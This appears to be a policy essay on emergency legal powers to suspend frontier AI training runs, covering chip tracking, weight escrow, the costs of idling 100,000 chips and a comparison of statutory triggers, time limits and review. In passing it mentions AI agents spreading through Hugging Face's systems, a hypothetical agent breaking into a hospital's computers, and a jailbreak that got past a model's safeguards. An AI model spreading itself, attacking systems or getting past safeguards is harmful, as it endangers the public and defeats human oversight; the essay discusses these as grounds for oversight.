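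The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop chip smuggling to China, would require chips to be tracked through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence.

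In November the Senate was considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, and the Act may be one of them. Location signals would help officials find hardware but would not stop a run.

Remote controls would add less in the United States than their supporters sometimes suggest, because marshals can reach a data centre in Ohio within hours and officials can phone its operator even sooner. They would be more useful abroad, where American officials can't enter data centres. But Ansari expects other countries to object to chips that Washington could disable, and those countries might buy chips elsewhere as a result.

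### Securing the weights

A developer may have many copies of a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a setup that saves each checkpoint on drives beside the chips and then copies it to cloud storage. The developer may have other copies at a backup site, on the computers where it tests the model, and with partners. Cloud companies often keep their own duplicates in case a drive fails.

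Officials would start with the company's storage records, which should show where the training system sent each checkpoint and who opened it. They could then search a large storage system quickly for exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, short codes calculated from each file's contents that match when the files are identical. Modified versions have different fingerprints, so officials would need the company's records to find them. They should also question the engineers under oath, because logs only show what the company's systems recorded. Even a careful search could not prove that no other copy existed.

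An American court can order an American company to secure a copy of the weights that it controls abroad, in Norway for example. If the company refuses, or a Norwegian partner holds the copy, officials will need Norway's help. Governments should arrange such help before an emergency with the countries that host large data centres.

Once officials have found the copies of the weights, they could put one in sealed escrow and have the company delete the others. They would encrypt the file and record its fingerprint so a judge could later confirm that nobody had changed it. They could also divide the key among the agency, the court and the developer so that any two of them could open the file together. Ansari calls shared cryptographic control over starting a training run speculative because no prototype exists. Dividing the key to a stored file is much easier, and companies already protect valuable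 keys this way.

Unlike deletion, escrow lets the developer get its model back if officials were wrong. But any stored copy can be stolen, and the government might decide to use the model, which is a realistic worry after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. With a divided key, the agency could not open the file alone. The statute should let the court agree to open it only for investigation, safekeeping or return.

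None of this works for weights the developer has already published. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or repair a published model. At one gigabit per second, a person could download a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours, so people in dozens of countries could have it by the next morning. Officials could ask websites to remove the file, which would slow its spread, but existing copies would keep working without contact with the developer.

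Barnett and colleagues suggest research into last-resort measures against an AI system that has spread across ordinary computers, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid. A shutdown like that would cause great harm, which is a strong reason to secure the weights before anyone publishes them.

### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips at one site and keeps backup checkpoints at another. The developer needs 1,389 GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

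*How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, the venture capital firm Wing's analysis of purchase orders reviewed in August 2026, puts the price of a GB300 rack at about $5 million. A source told Tom's Hardware that it was $6 million to $6.5 million. At those prices, the racks would be worth about $6.9 billion to $9 billion. If the government confiscated them, it could owe far more than the $3 billion that 100,000 chips would cost at $30,000 each.

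EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. At that price, idling 100,000 chips would cost about $26 million a day in lost rent, or $781 million over a 30-day suspension. This is probably too high, because a company renting out so many chips at once would have to accept a lower price. Counting only the racks' loss of value, the cost is about $4 million to $5 million a day if they last five years.

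The racks would draw between 167 and 194 megawatts at full power, based on RDP's and Wing's figures for each rack. If electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour, switching them off would save less than $400,000 a day.

By comparison, the computing work lost in a sudden stop costs little. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that a failure on about 16,000 chips wastes an average of 4,096 chip-hours if the system saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. On 100,000 chips, the loss would be 25,000 chip-hours, worth about $270,000 at the November price. That amount should not make officials hesitate if they fear an immediate attack.

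The table gives rough estimates for carrying out the order. They assume that the company cooperates, that officials already have any warrants they need, and that a full checkpoint takes up ten terabytes.

| Step | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect both sites from the internet and turn off automatic deletion | The company's staff on duty, with officials on the phone | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Save a final checkpoint and end the run | The company's engineers | 10 to 30 minutes |
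| Reach both sites and secure the entrances | 20 officials | 4 to 12 hours |
| Count and seal the racks | 20 inspectors, working in pairs | About 12 hours |
| Copy the checkpoint into escrow and check the copy | 4 specialists | About 6 hours |
| Search for other copies | 10 investigators | 1 to 3 weeks |

The first two steps should stop the run within an hour, and officials could seal the racks by the end of the next day. The backup site needs attention at the start, even though it may have few chips, because the developer could use its checkpoints to resume the run somewhere else.

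Staffing both sites would take about 60 people. That assumes eight guards and two technical inspectors on duty at the main site, two guards at the backup, and five people to cover each post around the clock. An agency could borrow most of the guards from other parts of the government. The inspectors would be harder to find at short notice, because they would need to understand both liquid-cooled hardware and AI training.

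Removing the racks would be a much bigger job. If a team of four could disconnect and pack two racks in a shift, 160 people split evenly between two daily shifts would need about 17 days to move the nearly 1,900 tonnes of equipment. A developer with two weeks of training left could finish its model in that time, so officials would still have to stop the run before removing the chips.

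## Triggers, time limits, reporting and review compared

Engineers could stop a training run on 100,000 chips in under an hour, but investigators might need three weeks to look for copies of the weights. An emergency statute therefore has to let officials act within minutes and specify how long they may keep the machines idle while they find out whether the halt was justified. Most existing laws and drafts are better at providing for fast action than at setting how long a halt may last. Three older American statutes have time limits that a drafter could learn from.

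### Clocks in three older statutes

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue a 60-day order under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, but it must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. If the EPA sues within the 60 days, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Between 1977 and 1990, an order lasted only 24 hours, or 48 once the EPA had sued, unless the court extended it. A regulator with only 24 hours practically has to write the lawsuit before issuing the order, which might work for a smoking chimney but would hardly work for an AI model that testers have only begun to examine.

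Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run during a war or an emergency such as an electricity shortage, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. Other orders have no fixed time limit.

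In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open. State and federal regulators had already found that the grid did not need the plant, according to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026). Wright kept renewing the order. On 11 September 2026, in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down one of the orders, which had expired more than a year earlier.

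Wright issued a seventh order on 13 November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). It runs to 12 February 2027 (Planet Detroit, 2026, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*), by which time the plant will have run under 90-day orders for about 630 days. In December the appeals court rejected the department's attempt to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open and, according to Canary Media, wants to recover its extra costs from electricity customers in the Midwest.

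Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to seize computers. After proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president may shut down radio stations and some other devices that emit radio waves, and remove their equipment. This power has no end date. A similar power over wire communications requires war or a threat of war, and ends no later than six months after the threat does, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. The statute also lets Congress end the wire power sooner by concurrent resolution, but the Supreme Court made that kind of vote unworkable in 1983.

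LawAI thinks a president could conceivably use the radio power to close a data centre, because computers emit radio waves. But the argument is weak, because the law covers only devices suitable for navigation at a distance of more than five miles. Franklin Roosevelt issued an executive order on the use and control of radio stations three days after Pearl Harbor, which LawAI seems to overlook when it says nobody has ever used this power.

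### The powers side by side

For laws not written for AI, the fourth column gives the nearest equivalent to suspending a run, shutting down a system, immobilising chips or taking custody of weights.

| Power | Who decides | On what finding | Which act | How long | Who must be told, and when | Who reviews | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | President, without a statute | A strike would endanger troops | Custody of plants, to keep them running | No end date; 55 days until the Supreme Court ruled | Nobody by law; Truman told Congress the next morning | Courts | Unsettled |
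| Defense Production Act, allocation orders | Commerce, after another department certifies the need | Necessary or appropriate for national defence | Redirecting chips, which may interrupt a run | No limit | The company, in the order | Commerce, then courts | Government, for computing it buys |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), after Congress declares war or an emergency | Necessary to common defence and security | Suspension and custody | No limit stated | No duty stated | Courts | Government, for damage from recapture or operation |
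| Atomic Energy Act, section 186 | NRC | Extreme importance to security or public safety | Custody | No limit stated | The company; notice may follow the seizure | NRC and courts, afterwards | Government, for use of the plant |
| NRC immediately effective order | NRC | Public safety requires it, or the violation was wilful | Suspension or shutdown | Until the NRC lifts it | The company, with reasons, in the order | NRC, then an appeals court | The company |
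| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | Freezing foreign-linked chips, weights or contracts | One year, renewable by notice | Congress, immediately and every six months | Courts | Usually the owner |
| June 2026 order | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use abroad | Shutdown, in effect | "Until further notice"; 18 days in practice | The company, by letter | Courts, on narrow grounds | Anthropic and its customers |
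| Center for AI Policy draft | Administrator, then president | Major security risk | All four | Two months without the president; one year without Congress | Congress, every year | Courts | The company; the 2025 version promised to compensate innocent parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident has occurred | Shutdown | No end date | Users, as soon as practicable; Congress, with no deadline | The Secretary, then an appeals court | The company |
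| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or shutdown | Lapses unless renewed on fresh findings | The company, with conditions for lifting the order | Courts | The company |
| British new clause 12 | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI helped cause a compromise posing catastrophic risk | Shutdown | No end date | Parliament, within seven days | High Court | The operator, unless the court awards compensation |
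| EU AI Act | European Commission | Necessary and appropriate, usually after an evaluation | Withdrawal from the market | No fixed limit | The company, beforehand or soon afterwards | EU courts | The company |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | Pollution regulator | Imminent and substantial endangerment | Shutdown | 60 days, then a court decides | State and local authorities, beforehand | District court | The company |
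| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | Electricity shortage or other emergency | None; it keeps plants running | Often 90 days, renewable | Nobody beforehand | Appeals court | Those affected, on agreed or official terms |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | President | War, disaster or other national emergency | Closing stations and removing equipment | No end date | The public, by proclamation | Courts | Government, but only for use or control |

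Officials use a power more often when it is easy to trigger. The NRC seems never to have been able to use section 108, because Congress has to act first. By spring 2026 the Department of Energy had issued more than 40 orders and extensions under section 202(c) in about a year, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*. That was more than in any comparable period in two decades. But a very demanding trigger doesn't necessarily protect companies, because officials who can't use one law may look for another, as Lutnick did with export controls.

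The Clean Air Act and the Federal Power Act put similar time limits on emergency orders, but the EPA must go to court to keep an order in force beyond 60 days, while the Energy Secretary need only sign a new order to continue one beyond 90 days.

The government usually pays for property it uses, but not for activity it stops. Having to pay discourages officials from taking chips they don't need, but an indefinite suspension may cost the government almost nothing, even though it could ruin a developer.

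### What officials must find, and who must agree

Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to prove and gives officials the least room to invent an emergency. A judge can check whether an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, but can't check in the same way whether a half-trained model would have done so. If officials can act on forecasts, they may find one to justify stepping in whenever they want. The appeals court in the Campbell case warned that such a loose definition of an emergency would let the Department of Energy step in often and without legal support (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

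The argument for acting on a credible risk is that a training run produces a file that anyone can copy. If officials wait until the model hurts someone, it is too late to stop it by suspending the run.

The Campbell ruling suggests a workable compromise, in which the harm can lie in the future as long as the need to act is immediate. At the hearing in May, a judge asked about a shortage that was still some way off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026). The D.C. Circuit decided that the law covers a risk of substantial harm if that risk requires immediate action and the department has to act because the states cannot or will not.

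This test fits a training run quite well. If a run has ten days left, officials have ten days to prevent the first finished copy, even though the model might not attack a power station until months after its release. Officials should also have to explain why the developer's own precautions would not be enough, since an emergency order adds little if the developer has already paused the run and let inspectors in.

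A House bill on energy would instead limit section 202(c) to emergencies that already exist or "will occur within 6 months", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. A fixed period is simple to apply, but six months would be too loose for AI, because a determined official could claim that almost any new model might cause a disaster in that time.

Letting one official decide is fast and makes clear who is responsible. Requiring two people to agree can cause delay if one can't be reached, and each may rely on the other to have checked the evidence. But a second signature can catch a mistake or restrain someone with a grudge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination of an emergency order*, an emergency order addressing attacks and other threats to the electricity grid lasts 15 days. The Energy Secretary can reissue it only if the president confirms in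 writing each time that the emergency or the need for the measures continues.

The president can dismiss the Energy Secretary, though, so this arrangement protects against haste better than against a grudge they share. A Senate bill would instead let the department delay a plant's closure only if the grid operator asks. For AI, a technical institute that tests models could make that request, but nobody could act if the institute were slow or wrong. It seems better to let one official order a short pause and require a judge's approval to extend it.

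### How an order ends

Automatic expiry gives officials a reason to act quickly, because the company can resume training if they do nothing. But the model may still be dangerous when the order expires after 60 days, and an uncooperative developer could wait for that to happen.

Requiring Congress to renew the order would give a long suspension democratic support, which a president would struggle to get for a personal vendetta. But Congress let most of the Defense Production Act lapse in October 2025, and it could let a necessary order lapse too. Hundreds of legislators also cannot easily examine secret test results, and a large developer could lobby them far more effectively than a start-up could. Renewal by Congress makes more sense for a moratorium on the whole industry, while a court is better suited to an order against one company.

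Either way, a single time limit should cover an order and any later order based on the same facts. Otherwise officials can issue a new order every 90 days, as happened with Campbell. The power can be used briefly. During a 2023 heat wave in Texas, the department allowed 17 generating units to exceed pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

A company also needs to know whether a judge can stay the order (suspend it while the case continues). Without a stay, the right to sue may help very little. The Campbell ruling came more than 15 months after the order, and most training runs would be finished or obsolete by then.

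The argument against a stay is that wrongly lifting a suspension may let the run finish and the weights spread, which no later ruling can undo, while wrongly leaving it in place loses the developer time and money. But a complete ban on stays goes too far, because officials could then keep a weak case going for months. A statute could rule out a stay for the first three days and then allow a partial one, such as letting the run continue to its next checkpoint while keeping the weights offline.

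The Federal Power Act also protects a company that breaks an environmental law because it had to obey an emergency order, even if a court later sets the order aside. A cloud company that cuts off a customer under an emergency order needs similar protection, or its lawyers may advise it to wait for a court ruling before complying.

### Public reasons and graduated steps

A 1978 law on fuel for power plants requires the president to publish emergency orders. The president must also give Congress the reasons, beforehand if possible and otherwise within five days afterwards, according to the U.S. Code. Publishing the reasons lets customers and other developers judge whether an order was justified. After the June 2026 order, Rozenshtein had to infer the probable legal basis because the government had not published it.

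There is also a serious argument for secrecy, because criminals could use a report of how a user got past a model's safeguards to do the same. Officials could announce the order within a day, along with its legal basis and the activity it stops, and give the technical details privately to the judge, the company and the relevant committees of Congress. The company must see enough to answer the accusation and fix the fault. After that, there is usually less reason to keep the details secret.

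Powers that start with a pause and escalate to taking custody of hardware protect an honest developer from losing its machines because of a mistake. Officials can learn more during the pause, and many cases would end there. The AI Kill Switch Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, only asks the agency to consider such steps.

A dishonest developer might treat the pause as a warning and hide a copy of the weights. The first order should therefore pause the run and ban copying and deletion. Officials could then move to custody if the company disobeyed, if someone tried to steal the weights, or if new tests revealed a greater danger. They should be able to skip the milder steps if they record why those steps would fail, for example because the model is already attacking a hospital.

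### Abuse, and the danger of acting too slowly

The main objection to all of these powers is that a government could use them against its enemies. Rozenshtein described the June order as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected more broadly that emergency powers over AI are dictatorial. David Sacks, defending the government, replied that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

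The best protection against political targeting is probably a duty to treat equally dangerous models alike. Officials who receive a report about one company's model should run the same test on its rivals' models, and this might take only a few hours. They should also disclose to the judge who supplied the report and what the source might gain. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, but the next warning could come from a competitor that wants a few weeks to catch up.

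Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. In 1973, *Senate Report 93-549* found that old emergency proclamations were keeping 470 provisions of U.S. federal law in force, and that these provisions gave the president "enough authority to rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". The Campbell orders suggest that the temptation to rely on such powers remains.

Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a president facing an imminent disaster would act anyway. This is a good argument for having a statute, but not for making its powers open-ended. Congress could make the whole statute expire after five years. This would force another debate, though renewal can become routine, as it has with the Defense Production Act.

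The government might also want the technology for itself. The Communications Act lets the president close a station or have a government department use it. Having both powers may make sense for a radio transmitter in wartime, but it would be dangerous for AI. An official who wanted a model without its safety restrictions could declare it unsafe, take the weights and run them. An AI statute should forbid the government to use anything it takes under the emergency power. If the government needs a model for defence, it should have to ask Congress for separate authority and pay for it.

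Supporters of strong powers reply that safeguards can make a government too slow. A coalition of states led by West Virginia asked the full appeals court to reconsider the Campbell ruling, arguing that it had improperly limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The objection is stronger for AI, because OpenAI's agents took only about two days to spread through Hugging Face's systems.

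Most of these safeguards would not delay the first order, because they apply after officials have stopped the run. Writing a one-page finding takes about as long as saving a checkpoint. The greater risk is that a judge may later lift a justified order because the experts disagree. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring only reasonable grounds in the first few days and stronger proof after a month. This would not satisfy people who think that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a long halt, because faster procedures won't settle their disagreement with opponents about how much risk to accept.

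### A timetable from hour 0 to day 90

The timetable below is only an illustration. It combines features of the laws and drafts in the comparison with a few that they lack.

| Time | What officials must do | What the company can do | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Sign a finding that names the feared harm, the evidence and the reason for acting now; order a pause and ban copying and deletion | Obey without fear of lawsuits from its customers | Campbell ruling; Defense Production Act |
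| Hour 24 | Get a second official's written agreement; give the company full reasons; publish a short notice | Start preparing its answer | Grid-security orders; NRC orders |
| Hour 72 | Show a judge reasonable grounds, or the order lapses | Ask for a full or partial stay | Clean Air Act |
| Day 7 | Send the legislature a report, with a secret part if necessary; disclose how comparable models did on the same test | Challenge unequal treatment | British new clause 12; Anthropic's framework |
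| Day 14 | Publish an independent evaluation and the conditions for lifting the order | Resume some work under supervision | FRONTIER Act; Peach Bottom restart |
| Day 30 | Prove the case at a full hearing, or the order lapses | Claim payment for lost time if officials fail | Surface-mining law; Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft |
| Day 90 | End the order and issue no new one on the same facts, unless Congress passes a law or an ordinary proceeding has produced a ban | Return to work | None |

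Officials would need a judge's approval to seal chips or take custody of weights, except when someone was disobeying the order or stealing the weights. This should add little delay, because officials usually need a warrant to enter the building anyway, and a judge on call could decide both questions at once.

Suppose the run in the 100,000-chip example has two weeks left when the order arrives. The company's engineers disconnect both sites and save a checkpoint within the first hour. With a judge's approval, officials can seal the racks and put a copy of the checkpoint in escrow by the end of the next day. The judge hears the evidence at hour 72.

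If the judge lifts the order, the developer finishes its model about three days late. The idle chips would have cost it $78 million at the November rental price, or $12 million to $15 million counting only the racks' loss of value. If the judge upholds the order, investigators can finish looking for copies by day 21, before the full hearing on day 30.

By day 90 the lost rent would reach about $2.3 billion, or $360 million to $450 million on the lower estimate. Officials would then have to lift the order, even if they still thought the model was dangerous. The developer could restart from its checkpoint and finish the model on about day 104. The order would have given Congress or a regulator three months to make a permanent rule, but if neither had made one, the delay would have achieved little.

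The time limits would have started running with the June 2026 order, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Amazon had warned the government the evening before, so officials had almost a day to write down their reasons. They would have had to give Anthropic a full explanation by Saturday evening, and a judge would have heard the case by Monday evening. Anthropic could have argued that its rivals' models had the same weakness, and the government would have had to test those models before its report on 19 June.

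The judge might have restored the service that Monday or ordered something narrower, such as blocking the kind of request Amazon's researchers had used. But if officials had evidence that a group linked to China was exploiting the jailbreak, they could have presented it in secret, and the judge might then have kept Fable 5 offline until Anthropic had trained its new classifier. Lutnick withdrew the order on day 18, so it would never have reached the full hearing.

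None of these protections would have helped Anthropic if officials could still have used the export rules instead of the new statute. Congress would need to make the emergency statute the only way to halt a model because of a catastrophic risk, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act tries to do. Otherwise, a Commerce Secretary could avoid the three-day deadline by sending another letter under the export rules.
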